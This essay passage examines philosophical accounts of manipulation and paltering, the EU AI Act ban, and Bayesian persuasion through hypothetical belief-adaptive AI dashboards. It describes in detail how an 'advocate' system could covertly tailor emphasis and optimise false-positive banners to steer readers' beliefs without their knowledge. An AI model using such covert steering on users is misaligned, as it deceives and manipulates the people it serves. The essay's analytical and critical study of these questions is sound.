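Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, described another view as dominant among philosophers. On this view, manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, such as her ability to revise beliefs logically and to act on her own judgement. Rational persuasion is respectable because it engages these capacities, so it seems natural to think manipulation is wrong because it avoids or damages them.

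Bypassing a person's reasoning completely would take something like brainwashing. Gorin cites the example of a dean who has psychologists secretly implant new values in a professor to make her work harder. No version of the dashboard does anything like this. Eye-tracking experiments by He and colleagues suggest that people reason quite well from the points they look at, so emphasis changes what visitors reason from without stopping them from reasoning. All four versions are innocent by this strict standard, but so is almost every ordinary manipulator, including Janice's father.

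Subverting reason means preventing it from doing its job, and this comes closer to what a display can do. In one of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. He has said nothing false, but he has used a flaw her reasoning already had, which is that people react differently to the same figure when it is worded differently. The advocate does something similar when it learns that a visitor counts whatever is brightest on the page and then makes the improved streets the brightest. An unbiased visitor who ends up at 73% instead of 58% has reasoned from an emphasis that the advocate chose because it would mislead her in the direction the advocate wanted.

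The silent corrector uses the same kind of influence to support a visitor's reasoning. Gorin also gives a parallel for this, in which a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's own considered judgement but that the illness makes difficult. The framing substitutes for the reasoning that the depression has impaired. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient, though not wrongly, and uses the case as an objection to the dominant view. Anyone who keeps that view has to say that neither the doctor nor the corrector manipulates, at least when they have judged the person correctly. When the corrector wrongly flags an unbiased visitor, it impairs her reasoning, but the dominant view doesn't count this as manipulation because the harm is unintended.

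Some of Gorin's counterexamples involve no impairment. Candidate Green cares only about global warming but knows that voters won't elect her on that issue. She finds out which other policies are popular, adopts them whether or not she supports them, and argues for them persuasively. If the policies are also the right ones, her voters have good reasons to choose her and act on those reasons. Gorin still thinks she has manipulated them, because she picked the arguments for their effect and didn't care whether they were sound.

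A defender of the dominant view could reply that Green deceives voters about her plans, and that this deception explains our unease without any manipulation by argument. But a similar case could arise with the dashboard. The advocate might find that careful doubters respond best to a complete, balanced page with a clear explanation, and so show them the same page as the open assistant. The doubters would reason without error, but the advocate would drop the explanation as soon as something else won more support.

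Sunstein's definition is similar but allows for degrees. In an earlier book, which both Susser and colleagues and Klenk discuss, Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The open assistant engages that capacity most, since it shows a visitor her own guess and explains the gap. The silent corrector gives her more to think about but no chance to consider why she is seeing it. The advocate and the engagement optimiser engage her reflection only when doing so wins support or clicks.

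Critics focus on the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition. Susser and colleagues object that it builds a moral judgement into the definition. Sunstein accepts that secretly manipulating a kidnapper could be justified to save the victim. But if it is justified, it presumably engages the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as that capacity deserves, so by the definition it isn't manipulation. Klenk adds that many harmless influences don't try to engage reflection at all.

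According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein (2025) now doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, and proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, including manipulation by artificial intelligence. An approximate definition is enough for that purpose, as long as it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. This avoids the dispute over guilt trips, because governments are unlikely to ban them. It doesn't settle the case of the silent corrector, because people would disagree about whether governments ought to regulate it.

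### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts by observing that victims of manipulation have usually been led astray. On his account, which philosophers call the trickery account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to make another person fall short of such ideals, or further short than she already does.

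Noggle's account suits the dashboard well because its ideals cover attention as well as truth. Shakespeare's Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely without lying, by directing his attention to a misplaced handkerchief and other things that prove nothing. Noggle counts this as manipulation for the same reason that he counts a lie as manipulation. The account also explains why the same methods can be innocent. Someone might describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. This works on her emotions but moves her towards the ideal, and Noggle calls it a kind of counselling.

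In Noggle's account, the ideals that matter are the influencer's own. Just as someone who sincerely states a false belief is not lying, someone who sincerely tries to direct another person's attention to what matters is not manipulating them, even if he is wrong about what matters. A practical advantage of this account is that at least the influencer can always know whether an act is manipulative.

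On the trickery account, the silent corrector counts as counsel rather than manipulation, because the city thinks a visitor ought to give the improved streets more weight and helps her do so. Even an unbiased visitor who is wrongly flagged as biased has received bad counsel but has not been manipulated. She may find that distinction unsatisfying, since the page has misled her either way.

On this account, whether an advocate is manipulative depends on whether the advocate sincerely believes that a particular fact deserves a particular visitor's attention. Sincere belief that the speed limit works is not enough. Most campaigners believe in their cause, so the account would otherwise clear nearly everybody. Suppose the campaign knows that the shopkeeper's favourite fact is weak evidence about the limit as a whole, but puts it first because shopkeepers respond to it. The campaign is then manipulating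 her, however sincerely it supports the limit, because it is directing her attention to something it considers less relevant. A true believer who thinks that every doubter ought to look only at the green streets would not count as manipulative. Noggle accepts this result even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, and says such a person is guilty of racism but not of manipulation.

The account has trouble explaining manipulation through pressure. A guilt trip arguably produces more guilt than the situation warrants, so it fits, but a friend who threatens to sulk may not produce any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" tries to include these cases by holding that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that pressure induces the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't yet clear whether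 this will convince other philosophers. The dashboard exerts little pressure, so the revision matters less here than the original account's emphasis on attention.

Gorin's more relevant objection is that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation. People sometimes manipulate others towards what they sincerely think is best, and the martini drinker's friends are an example. If they are manipulators, a sincere wish to improve someone's beliefs isn't enough to clear the silent corrector of manipulation.

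### Not caring whether reasons get through

Klenk shifts attention from what manipulators try to do to what they fail to care about. On this account someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. He aims for another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. He disregards whether the method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for it.

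On this account, manipulation is careless influence. It resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which a speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. A manipulator may use good reasons, as Candidate Green does, but he uses them only because they work. The account also covers Janice's father, who wants her to stay at home and would have used guilt whether or not it helped her judge how dangerous New York is.

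In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals reasons to a person if it makes her more likely to respond to those reasons because she recognises them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion. The paper also offers a counterfactual test: would the influencer have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons?

Few people can answer that question about their friends, but a city could answer it about its software, because the answer depends on what the system ranks layouts by. The advocate ranks them by the support they win, so it would keep a persuasive layout that explained nothing, and it therefore fails the test. The open assistant's designers would have a reason to change the display if they found that people were copying the recommended answer without understanding it.

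The silent corrector may or may not be manipulative, depending on how it corrects the reader. The biased visitor counts each improved street at half weight. One layout might set improved and worsened streets side by side, so that she notices what she has been passing over and counts each street once. Another might make the improved streets so conspicuous that they count double, which cancels out her halving. Both layouts bring her to the correct 58%, but only the first lets her see why it is correct.

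A corrector that scores layouts only by how close visitors come to the normative posterior does not favor the first kind of layout. Because accuracy is the silent corrector's only aim, it would count as manipulative on Klenk's account, which also classes paternalists as manipulators when they care about people's reasons but not about revealing them. On the same account, a corrector that accepted only layouts of the first kind would not be manipulative, even if it never disclosed that it was tailoring the page. Susser and colleagues would disagree, because they would consider the secrecy enough to make it manipulative.

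Klenk's account is very broad. It counts parents who distract a toddler from a tantrum as manipulating her, and probably also a man who wears his best suit on a first date to make a good impression. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is harmless and intends the term to be morally neutral. Calling the dashboard manipulative is therefore a weaker objection on Klenk's account than on Noggle's, and a critic would have to explain separately why carelessness is objectionable on a city's website but not in parents distracting a toddler.

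### When nobody intends a belief

The engagement optimiser is a test case for all of these accounts. Its layouts are meant to keep readers on the page, and if they also make doubters more doubtful, that is only a by-product.

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that philosophers might impose. The general one is that a manipulator must be capable of forming intentions, which present-day software arguably is not. The optimiser is then only a tool, and the question is whether the people using it manipulate. The specific one is that a manipulator must have a particular intention, such as the intention to lead someone astray that Noggle requires. The city has no such intention, so it doesn't manipulate on the trickery account, unless it sets out to distract people with streets it knows are irrelevant.

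One reason to require intent is that, as the philosopher Marcia Baron points out, it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone and say that you hadn't meant to and hadn't noticed. But Baron doesn't think a manipulator has to plan the victim's mistake. It can be enough that he aims to get what he wants and is reckless about how he gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call the presents manipulative, although she never consciously meant to cause guilt.

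The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things one could say about an algorithm that stumbles on a manipulative design:

- Manipulation doesn't require any state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates.
- It does require one, so the algorithm doesn't.
- The algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or has a "manipulation-like" influence.
- It manipulates if it operates without any concern for how its influence works.
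- It manipulates if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this.

The last two are the most useful for judging the dashboard, because they focus on things the city can control. Klenk's definition also fits the case fairly directly. The city wants visitors to stay and doesn't care whether the layout shows them any reason to. That makes the optimiser manipulative, but strictly speaking it manipulates visitors only into staying. Their gloomier opinion of the speed limit doesn't count, because it is a side effect and the definition covers only what the influencer aims at.

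So even on the account least favourable to it, the optimiser doesn't clearly manipulate beliefs. Its use may still wrong the visitor, just as a driver who never meant to hit anyone can be at fault for not looking. At first the city may not know that the layout distorts what people believe. But if it leaves the system unchanged after its own surveys show the distortion, it starts to look reckless in Baron's sense.

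### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four versions as the city would ordinarily run them. A "no" means that the version doesn't manipulate according to that account, though it may be objectionable for other reasons.

| Account | Open assistant | Silent corrector | Advocate | Engagement optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the city means to hide the tailoring |
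| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason | No | No, even if it misjudges someone by accident | Yes, if it knowingly exploits a flaw in her reasoning | No, for lack of intent |
| Sunstein's earlier definition | Hardly | To some extent | To a greater extent | To a greater extent |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes, unless it sincerely thinks the chosen facts matter most | No, unless the city means to distract |
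| Carelessness | No | Yes, if only the resulting belief counts | Yes | Yes, in getting her to stay |

The advocate is manipulative under almost every account and the open assistant under almost none, so the choice of account makes little practical difference for these two. The verdict on the silent corrector varies between accounts because each account bases it on a different feature of the system.

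Changing one feature at a time shows this. If the city adds a prominent notice explaining the tailoring, the influence is no longer hidden, but it still counts as careless because the layouts and the way the system selects them stay the same. If the city leaves out the notice and instead rejects any layout that merely offsets one error with another, the influence is still hidden but no longer counts as careless. If an official who privately thinks 58% is the right answer sets the target at 70%, the official is using the system to mislead people deliberately. The display then counts as manipulative on Noggle's account too, although a visitor would see no difference in kind.

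Removing an error therefore clears the corrector of manipulation only if direction is all that matters. The martini case and Gorin's depressed patient are both reasons to doubt that. In each, someone ends up where she would want to be, but the person who got her there still seems to have manipulated her. The defence also depends on the correction being accurate. In the earlier example, only 40% of the visitors flagged as biased really were, so a city that appealed to its good results would be wrong about most of the people it had corrected.

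Some philosophers doubt that one definition could sort these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects that the target doesn't want. The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to the clear cases, and there is no sharp boundary. The advocate has most of them. The silent corrector lacks transparency but may not exploit any weakness or have unwanted effects, which would make it a borderline case. That would also explain why people who fully understand the system still disagree about what to call it.

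### What European law prohibits

Legislators can't leave borderline cases open in this way, because companies need to know what they may sell. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They treat its conditions as cumulative, so a system is prohibited only if it meets all of these:

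1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
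5. The result is significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to be.

The open assistant might not meet even the first condition, because it could run on a fixed formula and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The three versions that infer or predict something about visitors are more likely to count as AI systems.

The second condition borrows from several of the philosophers' accounts without adopting any one of them. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but its preamble describes both techniques that people don't notice and techniques that they notice but still can't control or resist, so the Act can cover the open manipulation that Susser and colleagues exclude. "Purposefully" seems to require intent, but under the Commission's guidelines a system can qualify after learning manipulative techniques that nobody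 meant it to use. Together with the words "or the effect" in the third condition, this means that the engagement optimiser isn't exempt just because the city had no belief in mind.

The third condition is about impaired decisions, so the city can defend the silent corrector when it identifies a visitor's bias correctly. She is then better informed than before. If it wrongly corrects an unbiased visitor, she is worse informed, and the city would have to argue that the impairment to her decision wasn't appreciable.

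The fourth condition is hard to meet when a display influences only belief. A visitor who leaves with too favourable a view of the speed limit has formed an opinion, but she hasn't obviously made a decision. If she later votes for a councillor or signs a petition, a regulator would have to show that the page caused her to do it. A lawyer could argue for a broad reading of "decision", because European consumer law, from which the guidelines take some of their concepts, interprets a consumer's decisions broadly and can count the choice to keep scrolling as one. That argument would help against the engagement optimiser, which is designed to keep people on the page, but it would help less against an advocate who changes a visitor's mind and lets her leave.

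Even if the page changed a reader's vote, the fifth condition, significant harm, would still have to be met. The preamble mentions important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and a mistaken opinion about 40 streets is none of these. The harm doesn't have to be intended, but it has to be significant and at least reasonably likely. If a campaign against the limit used the same methods and got it repealed, and more people were injured, the harm would be serious enough, but the regulator would have to trace that harm from the page through thousands of votes to a collision.

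A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a city might face a smaller penalty or none. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what counts as a decision or as significant harm.

The same design could easily be illegal if it were used for another subject. Suppose a clinic's AI system infers that a patient is afraid of surgery and, to save the clinic money, shows her the 10% death rate in large type and the 90% survival rate further down. If she refuses an operation she needed and would otherwise have accepted, every condition is arguably met. If she has the operation anyway but still believes it was more dangerous than it is, the system has distorted her belief in the same way without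 changing her decision.

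## How true information can mislead

Everything the clinic told its patient was true, including the 10% death rate it printed in large type. The page misled her because she assumed that the figure in the largest type mattered most. That assumption is usually sensible, since editors put important things first in case readers run out of time, and readers save work by trusting the order.

A visitor who trusts the order of the streets on the speed-limit dashboard may wrongly think that those at the top matter most for judging the limit, or that they are typical of the rest. The mild doubter from earlier started as if she had seen injuries fall on three streets and rise on seven. If she looks only at the first row, which shows eight streets where injuries fell, and treats them as a fair sample, her count becomes 11 falls out of 18, or 61%. A random eight of the city's 40 streets would usually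 include about five falls and three rises, which would take her to 8 out of 18, or 44%. Seeing all 40 streets would take her to 58%.

If she knew that the first row always shows improved streets, she would learn from it only that at least eight of the 40 had improved, and she already expected about 12. She is mistaken about how the city chose the row, though her arithmetic is correct and every street in it is real.

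### Misleading with true statements

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) use that old word to mean misleading people without saying anything false. They divide a lie into three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are false, and the listener gets a false impression. Paltering has the intention and the false impression but not the false words. For example, Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could mention that he reached the finals of a world championship without adding that one pair in ten did. Politicians palter when they describe an extreme case and let voters assume that it is common. The advocate does much the same when it shows a parent the streets near schools and lets her assume that the other streets fared just as well.

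Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying. It is harder to detect, and a palterer who is caught can say that the listener misunderstood, so people have less reason to avoid it. There is evidence that people find paltering easier than lying. In an experiment from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could admit the truth or say that it never had. The other could admit the truth or reply that it drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. In the first group 55% lied, and in the second 71% paltered, although the lie gave a better chance of a small bonus.

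People who are deceived this way are less forgiving. In later experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that once people discovered the deception, they judged paltering about as harshly as lying, and thought it worse when the palter answered a direct question. A visitor who types "Where did injuries rise?" into the dashboard's search box and gets the green map therefore has more reason to complain than one who sees the map when she opens the page.

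The silent corrector is harder to accuse of paltering. Schauer and Zeckhauser set aside speakers who exaggerate to offset a listener's bias, such as parents who overstate the dangers of smoking to children who would otherwise underestimate them. This leaves the listener with a more accurate belief, so it isn't obviously wrong. The corrector does the same for a visitor whose bias it has estimated correctly. If it wrongly flags an unbiased visitor, that visitor gets a false impression, but nobody intended that, so it isn't paltering either.

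The city may still be paltering about the page itself. *Paltering* includes examples of people who knowingly leave a false impression uncorrected, such as someone who gets better treatment because he looks like a celebrity. The city likewise lets visitors keep assuming that everyone sees the same page.

### Deception or manipulation?

Rogers and colleagues call paltering a form of deception. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) defines deception more narrowly, as convincing someone of a falsehood by means of a false message. The message can be an action, as in Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase in plain view so that people will think he is leaving on a journey. It can also be false by implication. The car seller's remark about the cold start implies that the car has had no problems, so it would count as deception under this definition too.

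The disagreement is about influences that imply nothing false. Suppose two shops charge 3% more for payment by credit card. One calls this a surcharge, while the other advertises a discount for cash and expects customers to conclude, wrongly, that it is the cheaper shop. In Cohen's view, the second shopkeeper manipulates customers without deceiving them, because the sign is accurate and the error comes from a lapse in their own judgement. Cohen distinguishes giving bad information to people whose judgement is sound, which is deception, from making their judgement work badly, for example by drawing attention away from something relevant. Cohen considers deception normally worse, because we have a strict duty not to communicate falsehoods but at most a weaker one to ensure that others reason well about truths.

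By this standard, the dashboard can deceive visitors only if its emphasis implies a claim. Showing eight green streets under the heading "How our streets have changed" implies that they are typical, and most competent readers would take them that way. If the city chose them because they aren't typical, it has deceived its visitors. Printing the improved streets in a brighter green implies nothing in particular, so at worst it is manipulation.

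Critics reject this way of dividing the cases. In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Fallis (2024) proposes a rival, evidence-based definition of deception. Others defend the traditional definition, under which anyone who intentionally causes a false belief deceives. Displays give the critics some support. Eye-tracking experiments by He and colleagues suggest that people reason well from the points they look at. If so, emphasis works by changing the information they base their judgements on, which resembles Cohen's description of deception even though all of the information is true.

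The choice of label also doesn't by itself determine how much harm a display does. A colour that slightly sways a million visitors could do more harm than a misleading heading that a few hundred people read.

### Leaving out evidence for the listener's own good

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who, unlike a palterer, wants the listener to end up with the truth. In one example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason to doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions that must all hold. The table applies them to the silent corrector.

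| Condition | Does the silent corrector meet it? |
|---|---|
| The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis | Probably, since it has a target for each visitor, such as 58% |
| The persuader sincerely thinks the thesis true and justified | Yes, if the city trusts its own calculation |
| The persuader knows of true information that the listener might treat as important evidence against the thesis | Yes: the 14 worsened streets, to which the biased visitor gives too much weight |
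| The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it will mislead | Unclear, because the 14 streets are still on the page |
| The listener has no compelling reason to expect this | Yes, on an official page that visitors expect to be even-handed |

A corrector that had no target figure and pointed out whatever a visitor had overlooked might not meet the first condition, and so might not be manipulative. Similarly, Breakey would not call it manipulation if Anna skipped the facts only to avoid wasting time on a side issue and didn't care who won. The advocate would not meet the fifth condition on a campaign's own website, where everyone expects one side of the story, but it probably would on the city's.

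The fourth condition raises the question of whether making evidence faint is the same as leaving it out. Breakey thinks that depends on the purpose. Putting a fact in the fine print to suppress it counts as leaving it out, but opening with the most telling points is acceptable on this test even if the others get less room, because nobody has unlimited time to make a case. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse the longer an exchange lasts. It would apply better to a single twenty-second visit than to a year of monthly visits that all began with the same green map.

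On a display, however, bringing one thing forward is hard to separate from pushing another back. The biased visitor has a prior of Beta(2, 6) and counts each improved street at half weight. The corrector could brighten the improved streets until she counts them fully and reaches the correct 58%. It could instead dim the worsened streets until she halves those too, so that she counts 13 falls against seven rises and reaches 15/28, or 54%. The ratio of falls to rises is the same in both cases, yet Breakey's distinction would make the first layout acceptable emphasis and the second suppression.

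The city could run a more practical test by asking visitors, as they leave the page, on how many streets injuries rose. If visitors to tailored pages know this as often as visitors to the standard page, the tailoring has only changed what comes first. If hardly any visitors to tailored pages know, the city has in effect left out the 14 streets, even though they are all in the table.

The silent corrector also has a defence that Anna lacks. Breakey accepts that a persuader who leaves out evidence she knows the listener already has isn't manipulating. The corrector flagged this visitor because most of her clicks were on streets that had got worse, so the city has good reason to think she knows about them. This defence doesn't apply to an advocate that plays those streets down for someone who has never opened one.

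### Three objections from autonomy

Breakey thinks that rational manipulation wrongs the listener even when it leaves him with a true belief, partly because he hasn't consented to it. Bob agreed to a discussion in which he expected Anna to mention whatever he would find relevant. Her method works only while he doesn't know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test".

Anna also fails to respect Bob as someone who can reason. She has decided that he would handle the facts badly, so she works around him instead of discussing them with him. His belief is fragile, since he may abandon it when somebody else tells him what she left out, and he hasn't learned to handle such facts any better. Similarly, a biased visitor whom the corrector brings to 58% with brighter colours will undercount improvements again on the next page she reads.

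Even if Anna reasons better than Bob, she isn't entitled to make up his mind for him. Choosing what to learn, and from whom, is part of living one's own life, and many people value that choice for its own sake.

All three objections depend on Anna being right about the facts, and Breakey adds that people tend to overrate their own judgement. The silent corrector has a similar problem that can be measured, since most of the visitors it flagged in the earlier example weren't biased. A system that a government builds to suppress false information could also expand to suppress information that is true but misleading, and then whatever is politically unwelcome.

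The city might answer that visitors are responsible for their own beliefs and can always scroll down. Breakey's reply to the general argument is that a listener doesn't know what he hasn't heard. That reply is weaker in the dashboard's case, where the missing streets are a few clicks away, but it still partly applies, because a visitor who thinks she has seen a fair selection has no reason to look for the rest.

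Breakey also recognises exceptions. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and car buyers know that a salesman will concentrate on a car's good points. A scientist doesn't have to bring up pseudoscience. Teachers may choose what young children hear, partly because children have a weaker claim to autonomy. Breakey refuses to extend the exception for children to adults who misunderstand science. He therefore rejects the philosopher Stephen John's argument that climate scientists may conceal how they work when openness would lead the public to doubt sound conclusions.

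Another exception covers anyone who addresses a wide audience, because no writer can answer every reader's particular worry. This exception could apply to a standard dashboard but not to a belief-adaptive one, which has estimated which facts this visitor would find important and may be playing them down for that reason.

### Persuading someone who knows the method

Anna's method depends on Bob not knowing what she is doing. But a persuader can sometimes succeed with true information even when the listener knows exactly how the persuader produced it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to at least 50%. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, and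 must report the result honestly. The judge knows how often the investigation gives a positive result for guilty and for innocent people.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a flawed investigation that is always positive for the guilty and also positive for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

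| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

After a positive result, the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty. Her reasoning is correct. Her belief is 50% after a positive result and zero after a negative one, so it averages 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before. The prosecutor can't change that average, but he can arrange for her belief to reach the threshold as often as possible.

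He also can't make the investigation any more lenient. If it were positive for more of the innocent, a positive result would leave the chance of guilt below 50%, and the judge would stop convicting. For someone with a prior of p who needs to reach 50%, the highest rate of false positives that still persuades is

p / (1 − p)

With a prior of 0.3, this is 0.3/0.7, or three in seven.

The advocate could use the same method on the dashboard. Suppose the city introduces the limit in many districts and it works in only some of them. The advocate chooses a statistical test in advance and shows a green banner for each district that passes. A lenient test produces banners for all the districts where the limit worked and for some where it didn't. The model applies only to visitors who rely on the banner, since someone who reads the full figures can reach her own conclusion.

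### What knowing the priors adds

A persuader's best rate of false positives depends on the prior, so persuasion is harder when the prior is unknown. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a new prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants could be guilty. To be sure that a positive result would persuade the judge, the prosecutor would have to assume that only 20% are guilty and settle for fewer false positives.

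An advocate that must treat many readers alike has a similar problem, even if it knows each reader's prior. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the limit worked in a given district, and another thinks the chance is 40%. Each will support the limit there if her estimate reaches 50%. The advocate's own estimate is 30%. By the formula, the first reader tolerates a false positive rate of up to 0.2/0.8, or one in four, and the second up to 0.4/0.6, or two in three.

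If the advocate uses the stricter rate for both readers, it expects the banner to appear and persuade both in 47.5% of districts (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4). If it uses the more lenient rate for both, the banner appears more often, but the first reader ignores it. Tailoring lets the advocate use the highest rate at which the banner still persuades each reader.

| Rule for showing the banner | Reader with a prior of 20% | Reader with a prior of 40% | Average persuaded |
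|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for both | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Lenient rule for both | 0% | 76.7% | 38.3% |
| Tailored rules | 47.5% | 76.7% | 62.1% |

No single rule, even one with several kinds of banner, can do better than 47.5%. The figures assume that each reader knows the rule behind her own page, and that neither reader changes her mind just because the advocate disagrees with her.

Knowing the readers' priors thus raises the average persuasion rate from 47.5% to about 62%. All of the increase comes from districts where the limit failed, because the strict rule already persuades both readers every time in districts where the limit worked. The additional errors all fall on the reader who was more open to the limit from the start, because she needs less evidence and the advocate can give her less. When this reader sees a banner, she puts the chance that the limit worked at 50%,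 but by the advocate's own estimate it worked in only 39% of the districts where she sees one.

### Can full disclosure still exploit?

In *Exploitative informing*, Thorstad argues that the prosecutor's method can be exploitative even though it hides nothing. In Thorstad's version, a company called BigFarm goes to court every week to claim some small farm's land. It is entitled to the land in 30% of cases but wins 60% by running the prosecutor's experiment each time. BigFarm starts out knowing no more than the judge and reports every result, and the judge understands both the experiment and BigFarm's motives.

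The judge is right 70% of the time with or without BigFarm's experiment. Without it, she would always rule for the small farm and make 30 errors against BigFarm in every 100 cases. With it, she makes 30 errors in BigFarm's favour instead. BigFarm gets the whole benefit of the new information because it can afford to gather evidence and the judge can't, and because it designs the experiment solely to change her rulings.

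Her beliefs do become more accurate. The Brier score, here the average squared gap between her belief and the truth, falls from 0.21 to 0.15. An auditor who checked only whether people's beliefs became more accurate on average would therefore approve of BigFarm's experiment. To see the problem, the auditor would also have to check whom the remaining errors favour.

Thorstad argues that the judge can be exploited even if she consents and loses nothing. In Thorstad's example, a hiker dying of thirst agrees to become a stranger's servant for life in return for water. She consents and is better off than she would have been, but the stranger has plainly exploited her. It is harder to explain why the judge may refuse the evidence, because a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that, under certain assumptions, free information can't lower the expected value of a rational person's decisions.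 Thorstad suggests that the judge might reasonably count unfairness or manipulation as bad in itself, much as people turn down an insulting share of a sum of money even though taking it would make them richer.

The argument is more convincing about BigFarm than about the dashboard. The small farmers lose their land, and that wrong may explain much of our unease. BigFarm also controls the only evidence, while a visitor to the dashboard can open the table and read about all 40 streets. The two cases are more alike when the city decides what to measure. If it counts serious injuries but not minor ones, or stops counting after a good year, visitors have no other figures to consult.

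*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) uses a game theory model to describe another way to steer someone with the truth. In the model, a cautious player judges each move by the worst outcome it could lead to. Moving left could give her 0 or 2, and moving right could give her 1 or 3, so she goes right. Her opponent then chooses the outcome that gives her 3. But if the opponent truthfully promises in advance that moving left will give her 2, left becomes the safer choice. She goes left and gets 2 instead of 3, while the opponent does better than before. In longer games where each player makes n moves, with two options at each, the opponent needs at most n such promises to bring about any outcome this method can achieve.

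Good's theorem doesn't protect the cautious player because she doesn't revise any probabilities. She also never asks why her opponent is telling her this. The model applies only loosely to the dashboard, since it is about promises rather than statistics. A resident who judges the limit by its worst possible result could change her mind if the city promised to exempt one road, even if the promise told her nothing about the other streets.

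### When readers don't know the rule

The judge knows how the prosecutor produces his evidence, a protection that most visitors to a website lack. This limits him to 60%, because she would not trust a more lenient investigation.

Suppose the advocate's two readers believe that the page follows the strict rule, which shows a false banner in only a quarter of the districts where the limit failed, but the advocate actually shows the banner for every district. The banner carries no information, yet the readers revise their beliefs as if it did. The first reader moves from 20% to 50%, and the second from 40% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 73%. Both support the limit in every district, so the average share persuaded rises from 62% to 100%.

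Someone who looked up many districts might notice that the banner appeared every time, but a person who visits once, for twenty seconds, cannot.

The same ignorance lets emphasis on the dashboard strongly influence readers even when nobody chooses what evidence to produce. The mild doubter who saw eight improved streets moved to 61% because she mistook a selected row for a random one. If she had suspected that the row was picked to be as favorable as possible, she might have ignored it. That would protect her from the advocate, but she would also learn nothing from a city that chose its first row fairly.

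## Whether steering people toward true beliefs is permissible

The city that runs the silent corrector wants its visitors to be right about the speed limit, whether their guesses are too high or too low. That aim might justify the corrector even if its method is manipulative.

Philosophers discuss such cases as epistemic paternalism. The introduction to *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell 2020) gives the standard definition, which is interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for the sake of her own epistemic good, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the idea in 1991, took his main example from American courts, where judges may keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors who would give them too much weight. In a passage that Pritchard (2013) quotes in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, he compares this to parents keeping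 dangerous toys away from children, and writes that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly".

### The argument for the silent corrector

The case for the silent corrector has four premises:

1. People misweigh evidence.
2. They can't reliably correct themselves.
3. A change of emphasis would make their beliefs more accurate.
4. The page withholds no data and forces nobody to accept a conclusion.

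If all four are true, a defender concludes, the city may change the emphasis without asking.

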